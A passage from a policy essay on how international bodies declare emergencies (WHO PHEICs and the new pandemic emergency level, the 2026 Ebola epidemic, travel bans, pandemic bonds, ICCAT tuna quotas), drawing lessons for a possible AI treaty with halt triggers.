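After these changes, the country that had the accident was still responsible for rating it. The 2014 guidance "strongly" recommends that other countries refrain from "second guessing" the rating, because only the organisations managing the accident have the detailed information needed. The American mistake about the fuel pool supports this advice. But if the French authority had followed it in March 2011, it would not have published its Level 6 rating, and the public would have had only Japan's Level 4.

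## The pandemic emergency: a second, higher level of alarm

Until 2025 the WHO's Director-General could only declare a PHEIC or not declare one, whereas officials can rate a nuclear accident at any of seven levels. The 2024 amendments to the health regulations added a level above the PHEIC, the pandemic emergency, which took effect on 19 September 2025. It adds almost no duties to those of a PHEIC, and the treaty that would attach more to it is not yet in force. Its first major test was an Ebola epidemic that has killed more than 5,900 people in the DRC. Tedros declared a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency.

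### Why one level seemed too few

COVID-19 led to complaints that the yes-or-no choice left out levels of alarm both below and above the PHEIC. In January 2020 some committee members wanted a lower level, and by March the public wanted a higher one. Think Global Health, a publication of the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that critics blamed the WHO for assessing the outbreak slowly and governments for not carrying out the rules they already had. A new level of alert can do little to make governments follow those rules.

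The United States, which did not want a new pandemic treaty, sent the WHO a package of amendments in January 2022. The package would have let the Director-General issue an intermediate alert for events short of a PHEIC, and let the head of a WHO regional office declare an emergency of regional concern. Other governments added their own proposals, and negotiators ended up with more than 300.

On 1 June 2024 governments agreed on a small fraction of the proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations. They rejected an "early action alert", which would have let the WHO issue recommendations for events that were not public health emergencies of international concern (PHEICs), and they left out a proposed regional emergency. The closest equivalent to a regional emergency is the continental one that Africa CDC declared for mpox that August under its own rules.

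*The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, 2025) attributes the short list to governments' priorities and what they could agree on in the time available. Negotiators spent much of the last week on funding, because poorer countries wanted a new fund and the United States and some other rich countries resisted it. None of this explains why the higher level survived and the lower one did not. A likely reason is that the higher level applies only to outbreaks that are already PHEICs, so it doesn't draw unwelcome attention to any additional country. A lower alert would have covered many more outbreaks, and the governments affected would have worried about their trade.

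Whether a lower alert would help depends on what it replaces. In the earlier example of the port city, a declaration costs $1 billion and avoids $10 billion of losses if the disease spreads seriously. If it doesn't spread, the Director-General is blamed, which he dislikes as much as a $2 billion loss. A lower alert in this example would cost $0.2 billion, avoid $4 billion of losses if the disease spreads seriously, and attract no blame.

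| Probability of serious spread | What he does without the lower alert | What he does with it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Nothing, for no gain | Issues the alert, for a gain of $0.4 billion |
| 30% | Declares an emergency, for a gain of $2 billion | Issues the alert, for a gain of $1 billion |

The gains are averages for the whole world and leave out the blame the Director-General expects. At 15%, the alert recovers most of what would have been lost by saying nothing. At 30%, he expects $1.4 billion of blame from a declaration, so it is worth only $0.6 billion to him. He therefore prefers the alert, and the world is $1 billion worse off than it would be without the alert. The committee that asked for an intermediate level on 23 January 2020 would probably have used one that day, but a week later it might also have found it easier to put off the full declaration.

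### The definition, condition by condition

The amendments, which appear in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), limit a pandemic emergency to a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease, so a chemical or radioactive release can be a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. A pandemic emergency must also meet four conditions at once.

The disease must have wide geographical spread "to and within multiple States". It has to spread inside the countries it reaches, so a few infected travellers in each of twenty countries would not be enough.

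The outbreak must be exceeding the capacity of health systems "in those States". Because "States" is plural, an outbreak that overwhelms every hospital in one country does not qualify if its neighbours are coping.

The outbreak must be causing substantial social or economic disruption, including to international traffic and trade. The definition does not distinguish between disruption from the disease and disruption from other governments' reactions to it. Border closures that the WHO advises against could therefore help an outbreak qualify as a pandemic emergency.

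Finally, it must require rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, with "whole-of-government and whole-of-society approaches", meaning that health ministries need help from other ministries, businesses and communities. This condition is a conclusion about the response, and anyone who accepts that the first three are met would find it hard to deny, so it probably excludes very little.

A "high risk" is enough to meet each of the first three conditions. Without those words, the WHO could declare a pandemic emergency only after a pandemic had arrived. On 30 January 2020, COVID-19 had reached 18 countries outside China, but only a few of them had reported spread between people. The wide spread described in the first condition had not yet happened, and hospitals outside China were not overwhelmed. A Director-General who believed the early estimates of how quickly the virus spread could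 still have found a high risk of all three, while a more cautious one could have waited until March. The definition allows either decision because it does not specify how probable an outcome must be to count as a high risk.

### What a declaration changes

Under the amended Article 12, a Director-General who finds a PHEIC "shall further determine" whether it is also a pandemic emergency, using the same procedure as for an ordinary PHEIC. He therefore cannot declare a PHEIC and leave the higher level undecided.

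The legal consequences are also nearly the same. Where the amended regulations set out what follows a declaration, they refer again and again to a PHEIC, "including a pandemic emergency". In either case the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations and the WHO must coordinate the international response. The WHO must also work to remove barriers to medicines, vaccines, tests and protective equipment. This last duty is new, and it has several parts:

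- publishing assessments of what countries need and whether they can get and afford it
- using international schemes to allocate supplies, or helping to set them up
- helping countries to expand production and research, if they ask
- giving a country the technical file on a product within 30 days of a request, if the manufacturer consents

Governments, for their part, undertake to encourage companies in their territory to make access fairer, subject to national law and available resources.

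*Equity and Pandemic Preparedness*, a 2024 paper from the South Centre (an organisation of developing countries), notes that the WHO has limited authority to act effectively in these areas. Habibi and colleagues call the duty a possible "poisoned chalice". The WHO has to remove barriers to access but does not control patents, prices or technology transfer, and it may get the blame if rich countries again buy up the first vaccines.

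Critics who suspect that the new level mostly adds a name are therefore right about the regulations themselves. The name could still be useful, because it lets the WHO use a term close to "pandemic" early, with legal authority and published criteria. But it is unclear whether the word "pandemic" itself moved governments to act in March 2020. The new level could also do harm by making a PHEIC sound less serious. Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* already describes the PHEIC as the WHO's second-highest level of alert, and a government reluctant to act on a PHEIC can now wait for the WHO to declare a pandemic emergency.

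An AI treaty that graded risks would have the same weakness unless each grade carried different duties.

### The states that said no

Under the health regulations, unlike most treaties, an amendment binds every party that does not object by a deadline. In 2022 governments accepted an American proposal to speed up the process, cutting the time before an amendment takes effect from 24 months to 12 and the time for objecting from 18 months to 10.

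Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven of them (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) did so mainly because the shorter deadline left too little time for approval at home, and they intended to withdraw their rejections afterwards. Canada declared its support for the amendments in the same letter in which it rejected them, and Germany wrote that it "greatly regrets" having to object.

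The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, seem to have had political reasons, mostly a belief that the regulations interfere with national sovereignty. The United States had started the negotiations and welcomed the result in 2024, but President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The American rejection of the amendments reached Geneva that July, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

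If the WHO declares a pandemic emergency, it will use a level of alert that these states have not accepted. The legal effect is uncertain but probably small, because the recommendations that follow are not binding on anyone. The loss of American money and expertise will probably matter more.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The higher level would have real consequences under a separate treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, adopted it in May 2025. The agreement uses the definitions in the health regulations instead of setting its own trigger, so a finding by the Director-General would automatically activate duties for its parties.

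The most important of these concern supply. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would have to offer the WHO 20% of their current production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. For example, a company making 50 million doses of vaccine a month would set aside 10 million for the WHO and donate at least 5 million of them. In return, manufacturers would get quick access to samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, which they need to develop these products.

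The agreement leaves the terms of this exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which governments have not finished. They cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement will take effect only after sixty of them ratify it. Until then, declaring a pandemic emergency would not oblige anyone to supply doses.

The annex was due at the Assembly of May 2026. In July the WHO (2026) reported that the talks had made progress but that governments needed to keep negotiating. According to Euronews' *Recent virus outbreaks show urgent need to complete pandemic treaty* (2026), Tedros was still urging governments on 2 November to finalise the agreement without delay, citing the year's outbreaks of Ebola and hantavirus.

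The DRC has shared the samples and sequences that developers need for an Ebola vaccine, but it is uncertain what it will get in return. According to *Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (Armand Mbanya and Luchuo Engelbert Bain, Think Global Health, 2026), the American company Moderna has promised at least 500,000 doses of its vaccine for low- and middle-income countries if regulators license it. But the promise is part of a contract with the vaccine's funder, and it is unclear how many doses the DRC would get, when, or at what price.

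A finished annex would not have solved this entirely. The 20% share, which is the firmest duty, applies only in a pandemic emergency, the level of alarm that the WHO will declare least often and has not declared for Ebola. The agreement leaves supply during an ordinary PHEIC to whatever terms the annex sets.

### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

The cause of the epidemic is the Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus behind the earlier Ebola emergencies. There is no licensed vaccine or treatment for it, and GeneXpert, a common rapid-testing machine, cannot detect it. The Congolese authorities declared an outbreak on 15 May 2026. Uganda confirmed two cases in Kampala on 15 and 16 May, in travellers from the DRC with no apparent link to each other. Tedros declared a PHEIC on 17 May.

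Tedros did so before the Emergency Committee had met, which had never happened before, according to Health Policy Watch. He had consulted the governments of the DRC and Uganda, and if they agreed with him, Article 12 required him to ask the committee only about recommendations. But the same article lists the committee's advice among the things he must consider. The committee met two days later and agreed with him, so nobody had much reason to dispute whether he should have waited.

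Tedros treated uncertainty about the 2026 Ebola outbreak as part of what made it extraordinary, whereas in 2020 some members of the COVID-19 committee had treated uncertainty as a reason to wait. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that the DRC had only eight confirmed cases, alongside 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected.

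He also found that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. The statement addresses each of the three parts of the PHEIC definition but gives no reason for this second finding. Researchers had criticised the WHO's committees for this kind of gap in their explanations.

| Committee meeting | Confirmed cases in the DRC | Main recommendations that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | 8 by 16 May | Set up emergency centres, monitor contacts for 21 days, screen departing travellers and start clinical trials; no flight suspensions |
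| 18 August | 5,021 by 16 August | More detailed guidance on finding and treating cases; a new section on social measures, mass gatherings and travel within the DRC |
| 17 November | 11,613 by 17 November | Speed up trials, prevent infections in health facilities, shorten delays before diagnosis and care; targeted checks on exposed travellers |

WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that the committee agreed with Tedros that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. After the August meeting, he followed the committee's advice and reached the same conclusion, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). He kept the PHEIC in place after the third meeting and issued new recommendations a week later. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) mentions only the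 PHEIC in reporting that decision.

The quick declaration did not stop the epidemic. "It had a big head start, and we are still playing catch-up," Tedros told the committee in August (Xinhua, *WHO warns DRC Ebola epidemic poses high risk of further spread*, 2026). By then it was the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, after the West African one. On 24 August, a hundred days after the emergency declarations, the Independent Panel published a statement, *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak*, which called for more money, better access to vaccines and treatments, and closer coordination, all of which a PHEIC is supposed to bring.

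When the committee met on 17 November, Tedros put the toll at more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the full count for that day as 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths. A week later the totals had passed 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths. New confirmed cases fell from more than 90 a day in mid-August to an average of about 70 a day between late August and mid-November, so the epidemic had stopped accelerating but was still very large. The true numbers are probably higher, because 452 of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks before the November count happened outside treatment centres, where officials are more likely to miss cases.

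The case for the higher level was stronger in August than in May. Tedros called the risk of further spread across borders "high", and a traveller had just brought the virus to France. Kenya and Nigeria later had cases too. But Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July, and by mid-November Kenya and Nigeria were counting down the 42 days without a case needed to declare their outbreaks over. The virus had reached several countries but had spread widely only in the DRC, and there was little sign that it was overwhelming hospitals elsewhere. Judged by the wording of the first two conditions, Tedros's decision looks right.

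The higher level depends more on how widely a disease spreads than on how severe it is. An epidemic that has killed almost half of its confirmed patients can stay at the lower level as long as it remains mostly in one country. Upgrading the epidemic in August might have drawn more attention and money, but it would not have given the DRC any additional legal right to vaccines.

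## What governments must do once an emergency is declared

A declaration by the WHO's Director-General places very few duties on governments. It brings advice, coordination and sometimes money, but the WHO cannot order a state to act or penalise one that does nothing. Many governments have still responded by closing their borders to people from the affected country, against the WHO's advice.

### Advice, money and medicines

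The temporary recommendations that follow a declaration are "non-binding advice", according to the regulations that the WHO circulated in 2024. They can range from no special measures to screening departing passengers, quarantining people who may be infected, refusing them entry or destroying contaminated cargo. The Director-General must consider which measures would give enough protection with the least disruption to travel and trade. The advice can differ between countries, as in August 2026, when the WHO divided its Ebola recommendations among groups of states according to the risk they faced.

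Money for an emergency response comes from donors who choose to give it, as they did when they pledged $1.1 billion for mpox. Declaring an emergency does not automatically release any funds. Phelan and Gostin (2025) call the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations the most significant reform since the regulations were adopted, and list a financing mechanism among the additions. But the mechanism mainly helps countries find and apply for existing money, and build up their health systems between emergencies.

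Similarly, Craig and colleagues count faster use of new treatments and tests among the benefits of declaring an emergency, but each country's regulator still decides which products to authorise.

### Going further than the WHO advises

Article 43 of the regulations lets a government take stricter measures than the WHO recommends, under certain conditions. Suppose the WHO declares an emergency over the pneumonia in the port city and advises against travel bans. At noon on Friday a neighbouring country starts refusing entry to anyone who has been in the city in the past two weeks.

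The ban must protect health at least as well as the WHO's advice would. It must not restrict travel or intrude on people more than a reasonably available alternative that would protect the country adequately. The government must base its decision on scientific principles, the evidence of a risk to health and any guidance from the WHO. If the evidence is insufficient, the government may use "the available information".

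Refusing entry counts as significant interference with traffic, as does delaying travellers or goods for more than 24 hours. The neighbour therefore has until noon on Sunday to send the WHO its reasons. The WHO passes these on to other states and may ask the neighbour to reconsider. The neighbour must review the ban within three months. The port city's country can also ask for confidential talks about the ban, which the Director-General may now help to arrange. If the neighbour still keeps the ban, the WHO has no further power over it.

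So a government may lawfully disregard the WHO's advice, because the advice is not binding, but the conditions in Article 43 are.

### Travel bans during the Ebola emergency of 2014

When the WHO declared the West African Ebola outbreak an emergency on 8 August 2014, its Emergency Committee recommended against a general ban on travel or trade. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, used newspapers and government documents to identify which of the WHO's 194 member states imposed restrictions anyway, and when. Between late March 2014 and late January 2015, 44 did, for example by cancelling flights, restricting visas or demanding medical certificates. Only Gambia and Bahrain acted before the declaration, and almost half of the 44 acted within about two weeks after it.

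Worsnop then tested other explanations for this cluster. With the number of Ebola cases held constant, 1.29 more states a day imposed restrictions in those two weeks than at other times, or about 18 additional states in total. The increase remained after Worsnop controlled for media coverage. Richer countries were no more likely than others to impose restrictions in that period, which counts against the idea that fear among the WHO's main donors led to both the declaration and the restrictions.

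This is fairly good evidence that the declaration provoked some of the restrictions, but it comes from one outbreak with one declaration date. Two American health workers with Ebola had returned home on 2 August, and Spain confirmed a case on 7 August. Counts of cases and news stories may not capture how much such events frightened governments. A second wave of restrictions began in mid-October, just after a nurse caught the virus in Texas, so alarming news can evidently prompt bans without a new declaration. Worsnop also notes that countries with MERS, which the WHO never declared an emergency, did not face such barriers. That fits the claim that declarations provoke restrictions, although MERS also spread less easily.

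Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, reviewed travel restrictions in March and April 2015, mostly from official websites, and found usable information for 187 countries. Of these, 43 refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, and another 15 imposed other substantial restrictions, such as quarantine. These 58 countries (31%) had gone beyond the WHO's advice or disregarded it. In the Americas, 43% of countries banned entry, compared with 2% in Europe.

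Some of these measures could hardly have worked. Afghanistan, for example, required a doctor's certificate that a visitor was free of Ebola, but symptoms can take up to 21 days to appear, and tests can miss the virus before the third day of illness.

The article *Ebola* reports that travel restrictions also made it harder for medical supplies and health experts to reach West Africa, and that flights into Liberia fell from 27 a week to six. Many airlines had suspended flights on their own initiative, which the regulations could not prevent because they bind only states.

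### Did the COVID-19 travel bans break the rules?

On 3 February 2020, four days after the COVID-19 declaration, Seif Al-Abri, a senior health official in Oman, told a government committee that the WHO did not recommend travel restrictions. *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020) reports that half an hour after the meeting, Al-Abri learned that Oman was suspending flights to and from China. *Canada’s response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic* cites an International Organisation for Migration count of 174 countries, territories and areas with travel restrictions by 23 March. Almost all states ignored the WHO's advice this time, compared with about a quarter in the Ebola and H1N1 emergencies.

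Sixteen specialists in global health law argued in *The Lancet* that many of the early restrictions against China were illegal. Habibi, Burci and colleagues (2020), in *Do not violate the International Health Regulations during the COVID-19 outbreak*, gave three main reasons:

- Article 43 does not allow measures taken purely as a precaution, and neither the science nor the WHO supported many of the bans.
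- Governments had less restrictive and more effective options, including surveillance and screening at ports.
- The regulations require respect for human rights, so restrictions must be necessary and proportionate and must not rest on racism.

They added that at least two-thirds of the countries had not reported their measures to the WHO.

The first two reasons are open to challenge. Article 43 allows governments to rely on available information when evidence is insufficient, and in early February 2020 the evidence about a month-old disease was clearly insufficient. Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* reports that governments later told a WHO review committee they had acted because the virus was new, they knew little about it and their health systems had limited capacity. Symptom-based screening turned out to be a poor alternative because many infected travellers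 had no symptoms. *Managing borders during public health emergencies of international concern* describes the legal criteria as "somewhat malleable" in these conditions.

The failure to report is harder to excuse, because a government that is unsure about the science can still send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours.

### What early travel limits achieved

Critics of the legal argument reply that some early travel restrictions slowed the virus. The best support for this comes from China's own restrictions on people leaving Wuhan, rather than from foreign bans on travellers from China. In *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a synthesis of published reviews, Grépin, Aston and Burns (2023) report that the Wuhan restrictions prevented an estimated 70–80% of exported cases in the following weeks. In one model, the additional foreign bans prevented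 only a few hundred more by the end of February, partly because the Wuhan restrictions had been so effective. Two studies of Australia's ban found that it reduced imported cases, but one put the reduction at a few hundred and the other at a few thousand.

Even a ban that stops most infected travellers gives only a short delay, because the few who get through start an outbreak that grows exponentially. If the ban stops a share *r* of them, the outbreak reaches any given size later by

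delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *r*)).

| Share of infected travellers stopped | Delay if infections double every 3.3 days | Delay if they double every 6.4 days |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7 days | 13 days |
| 90% | 11 days | 21 days |

The formula assumes that the ban starts before the virus arrives, and a later ban gains less time. *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics* estimates that reduced travel from China prevented 226 exported cases between 28 January and 7 February 2020, a cut of 70%. Japan already had cases in mid-January, and the paper estimates that reduced travel delayed a major epidemic there by only about two days. In the model in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*, cutting up to 90% of traffic also had a modest benefit unless governments reduced transmission at home too.

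The evidence for the later closures is weaker. *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* used a database of more than 1,000 closures to match countries that closed their borders with similar countries that did not, controlling for domestic lockdowns. It found no evidence that the closures reduced the spread. However, Grépin and colleagues conclude that border controls were important in places that aimed to eliminate the virus and combined them with strong domestic measures. Long quarantines for arriving travellers also worked fairly well.

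The evidence is not very strong on either side. Of the 135 studies in the reviews, only 43 used observed data, and the rest were modelling studies. Just 12 of the 43 examined travel restrictions. A delay of one or two weeks helps only if a government uses the time to prepare, and most governments wasted February 2020.

### How bans discourage the next report

Travel bans harm the country that reported the outbreak, whether or not they slow the disease. Worsnop explains why governments impose them even though all would be safer if none did. Before an outbreak, every government benefits from a shared promise not to close borders, because it encourages early reporting. Once a disease appears abroad, a government under pressure from frightened voters may gain by breaking the promise. The next government to find an unexplained cluster of cases therefore expects others to close their borders to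 it despite the promise, which gives it a reason to delay reporting.

Governments have faced few consequences for breaking the promise. During the H1N1 pandemic, 47 states imposed trade or travel barriers against the WHO's advice, including bans on American pork. The United States warned some of them but seems not to have retaliated. The WHO is allowed to publicise such measures, but it did not name the offenders during that pandemic or the Ebola emergency. It depends on the same governments for money and cooperation.

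If declarations themselves provoke bans, as the Ebola data suggest, then a WHO that declares emergencies earlier could find that governments report outbreaks later.

### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank tried to make some outbreak funding automatic. After the West African Ebola epidemic, it set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which included up to $425 million of insurance for the world's poorest countries. Donor governments paid the premiums. Investors provided the cover from July 2017, partly by buying bonds that paid high interest but lost some or all of their value if an outbreak met set conditions. The payout did not depend on whether the WHO had declared an emergency.

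World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus, all of which an outbreak had to meet:

| Measure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Time | At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began |
| Cases | At least 250, with more than 20% of the total confirmed |
| Deaths | At least 250 in countries eligible for World Bank lending |
| Spread | More than one country, each with at least 20 deaths |
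| Growth | Cases rising exponentially in countries eligible for World Bank lending, as calculated by the modelling firm AIR Worldwide |

The conditions for Ebola also required deaths in more than one country. The bonds paid nothing for the Kivu outbreak because, as the Center for Global Development explains, 20 people had to die in a neighbouring country first. Michael Bennett, a World Bank official, told the journalist Strohecker that the bonds were meant to cover cross-border events. But early money has the best chance of containing an outbreak while it is still inside one country.

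The facility also had a smaller cash fund that its donors could release at their discretion. It paid $50 million for the Kivu outbreak in 2019, after $11.4 million for an earlier Ebola outbreak in the DRC.

The formula did lead to a payout for COVID-19, but slowly. The 12-week condition, counted from 31 December 2019, alone ruled out any payment before 24 March 2020. The outbreak first met the growth condition on 31 March, and AIR Worldwide confirmed this in mid-April after a second week of data. On 27 April, 88 days after the WHO's declaration, the facility allocated the maximum of $195.84 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The last of the money arrived by the end of September.

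The World Bank's *PEF allocates US$195 million to more than 60 low-income countries* (2020) shows how far the outbreak spread during the wait. The world's poorest countries had 4,653 reported cases when the outbreak met the last condition and 35,195 by 24 April, more than seven times as many. Delay can also make a response more expensive. For Ebola in 2014, the Center for Global Development cites WHO estimates that an effective response would have cost $5 million in the first month and $490 million four months later.

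In both outbreaks, people with discretion acted before the bonds' formula was satisfied, although the WHO took more than 11 months to declare the Kivu emergency. The bonds had one advantage over a committee, which was that nobody could argue for sparing the investors their losses once COVID-19 met the conditions. The payout was nearly twice the $107.2 million that donors had spent on premiums. Even so, the World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

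Using a formula as a trigger mostly shifts politics and self-interest to the stage when people choose the numbers. Olga Jonas, a Harvard health specialist quoted in GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*, wrote that the pandemic bonds' designers had made a payout less likely to appeal to investors. In an AI treaty with an automatic trigger, the governments and companies that might have to stop would also help set the threshold. If they based it on harm already done, as the bonds did with deaths, the halt would come after the damage. A formula also depends on honest and competent counting, and countries with few laboratories and doctors record only some of their deaths.

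### Did weak duties make declarations acceptable?

Under the health regulations, a government is expected to consider advice and to explain any measures that go much further than that advice, but a conditional AI treaty would require it to stop a costly project that its companies, and perhaps its armed forces, consider vital.

Some evidence suggests that states accepted the WHO's power to declare emergencies because a declaration requires so little of them. Worsnop reports that in the negotiations on the 2005 regulations at least some governments refused to commit to following the WHO's recommendations without exception, and suggests that the freedom to depart from them may have made agreement possible. The 2024 amendments kept the recommendations "non-binding" and made governments' new duties on funding and supplies "subject to applicable law and available resources". Four states still rejected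 the amendments, apparently for political reasons. Where a declaration can lead to binding orders, as in the Security Council, the most powerful states kept a veto.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because governments have never had to choose between the present rules and a version with binding orders. They also accepted real risks, since an affected country's government cannot block a declaration that can cost the country a great deal in lost trade and travel. Those losses can occur even though the regulations do not require anyone to impose them.

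Governments may have tolerated that risk partly because the next outbreak could start in any country, and each would want early warning if it started elsewhere. Governments already know that a halt to AI development would mainly affect the few countries with leading developers, above all the United States and China. Those two would have much more reason than any WHO member to insist on a weak duty or a veto over the finding.

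## Bluefin tuna quotas set against scientific advice

In ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, scientists advise on how much fish the fleets can safely catch, but member governments set the limit. In 2007 the governments allowed about twice the catch of eastern bluefin tuna that the scientists had advised, and the fleets may have caught twice what the governments allowed. The governments later cut the limit and the stock recovered. Since 2022 they have had a formula for calculating the limits. It has indicated a cut only once, and the governments raised that limit instead.

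### How ICCAT sets a limit

ICCAT's scientific committee, which draws its members from the national delegations, assesses each stock and advises on catches. The commission then sets a total allowable catch, the weight of fish that all fleets together may take from a stock in a year, and divides it into national quotas. The commission has about 60 member countries, according to Ruta Pesquera's *Unos 60 países negociarán en Portugal las cuotas de atunes* (2026). ICCAT calls its decisions "recommendations", but they bind its members. A government that formally objects in time is exempt, but its objection does not block the limit for everyone, as a Security Council veto would.

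The aim is to keep each stock large enough to support the maximum sustainable yield, the biggest catch fleets can take year after year without running the stock down. Overfishing means catching fish faster than this allows. A stock is "overfished" if too few fish are left to support the maximum yield, and it can remain so for years after overfishing stops.

ICCAT sets separate limits for two bluefin areas, the western Atlantic and the much larger fishery in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean.

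### Double the advice, then double the limit

A paper for the 2010 meeting of CITES, the convention on international trade in endangered wildlife, traces limits on the eastern fishery back to 1994, when ICCAT told members to hold their catches at recent levels and then cut them by up to 25% by the end of 1998.

In 2006 the scientists advised a catch of about 15,000 tonnes, and the governments set a limit of 29,500 tonnes for 2007. The actual catch that year was up to 60,000 tonnes, according to an independent review that ICCAT had commissioned. If that upper estimate is right, the fleets took 45,000 tonnes more than the scientists had advised. The governments had authorised about a third of this excess, and the rest exceeded the legal limit.

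ICCAT's reviewers reported in 2008 that its members' management of bluefin, especially in the east, was "widely regarded as an international disgrace". ENN's *Collapsing fishery gets tuna commission a blast from own review*, which carries an account by the conservation group WWF, lists the failings the reviewers cited. Members had under-reported, misreported or failed to report Mediterranean catches. Their fleets were still growing, fishing in former refuges, and taking many young fish as well as large breeding ones.

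The commission met in Marrakech that November. Its scientists recommended a 2009 quota of between 8,500 and 15,000 tonnes and a closed season in May and June, when the fish spawn. The governments chose 22,000 tonnes and let industrial boats fish until 20 June, according to The Independent's *Is this the end of the bluefin tuna?* (2008). EUbusiness presented the deal as a decisive strengthening of the recovery plan, since the limit had been 28,500 tonnes in 2008 and was due to fall to 19,950 in 2010. The American delegation had asked for 15,000 tonnes. Its head, Rebecca Lent, said in a statement from the US fisheries agency, NOAA (2008), that the commission had followed the science for the western stock but was still authorising "excessive fishing levels" in the east.

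### Why governments overrode the advice

A high catch limit benefits particular fleets immediately, but the losses come later and fall on everyone who fishes the stock. A country that holds a tenth of the eastern quota and negotiates a total 10,000 tonnes higher can land another 1,000 tonnes the next season. If the stock then shrinks, the country bears only part of the loss, and restraining its own fleet would do little good if the others kept fishing.

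Overinvestment in fishing boats made it harder to limit catches. A consultancy working for WWF (2008) estimated the catching capacity of the Mediterranean's purse seiners, boats that surround whole schools with a net, and concluded that the fleet urgently needed to shrink. Owners who have borrowed to buy these boats need fish to repay their loans, and they lobby the ministers who negotiate the limits.

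The science was also easy to dispute. The scientists recommended a range for 2009 with a top almost twice its bottom, and they worked from catch figures that the reviewers had found unreliable. Governments that failed to report their catches therefore weakened the advice that might have restrained them. Governments both supplied the evidence and decided what to do about it, much as a government with a suspicious outbreak answers the questions in Annex 2 of the health regulations itself.

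### The cuts of 2009 and 2010

In November 2009 the governments replaced the planned 2010 limit of 19,950 tonnes with one of 13,500, which was within the range the scientists had recommended a year earlier. They lowered the limit to 12,900 tonnes for 2011.

By then Monaco had proposed that CITES ban international trade in Atlantic bluefin, which would have closed the Japanese market to the Mediterranean fleets. CITES members rejected the ban in March 2010, by 68 votes to 20 with 30 abstentions. The timing suggests that the proposal still helped bring about the lower limit, which let ICCAT's members argue that they were now managing the stock properly. The damning review and the scientists' warnings of a collapse also put pressure on members to lower the limit, so it is hard to say how much the threat of a ban added.

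Enforcement changed as well. Under a catch documentation scheme, officials must validate the papers for each consignment of bluefin from the boat to the market, and importing countries can turn away fish without them. This power matters because so much of the catch goes to Japan. The Marrakech deal also shortened the fishing seasons and limited the capacity of the fleets and of the farms that fatten wild tuna in cages for sale. These controls may have mattered more than the catch limit itself, since most of the excess in 2007 was catch above the limit, and a limit of 15,000 tonnes would have achieved little if boats had kept landing 60,000.

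ICCAT had a second independent review in 2016, the *Report of the Second Independent Performance Review* by Spencer, Maguire and Molenaar. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Independent Review Calls for Improved Management of Atlantic Tunas and Sharks* (2016), the review found that management had improved, particularly for eastern bluefin, but raised a new concern about bigeye tuna.

### Did the cuts save the stock?

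By 2022 the eastern limit was back up to 36,000 tonnes, well above the limit for 2007. Neither bluefin stock was subject to overfishing as of 2021, according to slides from NOAA Fisheries (2025). There are three possible explanations, the most obvious being that governments finally followed the scientific advice.

One is luck with recruitment, the number of young fish that survive to join the stock, which varies greatly from year to year. Eastern bluefin start breeding at about age four, so any additional adults that appeared within three years of the cuts had hatched before the cuts were made. Natural changes in bluefin numbers can also be large. The stock assessment by ICCAT (2008) describes important fishing grounds that appeared or vanished during the twentieth century, and waters such as the North Sea and the Black Sea from which the fish had almost disappeared.

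The other explanation is that the early assessments were wrong. If scientists did not know how many fish the fleets were taking, they could not reliably calculate how many were left, so the stock may never have been as close to collapse as they feared. ICCAT has not determined whether either stock is still overfished, so nobody can say exactly how complete the recovery is.

The cuts matter under either explanation. A good generation of young fish rebuilds a stock only if enough of them live to breed, and a fleet taking 60,000 tonnes a year, including many juveniles, would have caught a large share before they could. Pacific bluefin, which had fallen to 2.6% of their historic population a decade ago, have also recovered substantially since governments restricted fishing under a rebuilding plan (De Augustinis 2026, *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help*). Good luck is a less convincing explanation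 for two recoveries than for one. Most likely, the cuts made the eastern recovery possible and favourable recruitment sped it up.

### A rule agreed in advance

In 2022 the governments adopted a management procedure, a rule that turns data on the stock directly into a catch limit. In the preamble to ICCAT (2022), the commission admitted that it had "often had difficulties" in setting limits from the scientists' advice, and that poor data had made it hard for the scientists to give robust advice. SeafoodSource's *ICCAT adopts skipjack management procedure, increases Atlantic bluefin TAC* explains that such rules are appealing because governments settle their response beforehand and avoid a long argument when a stock is in trouble.

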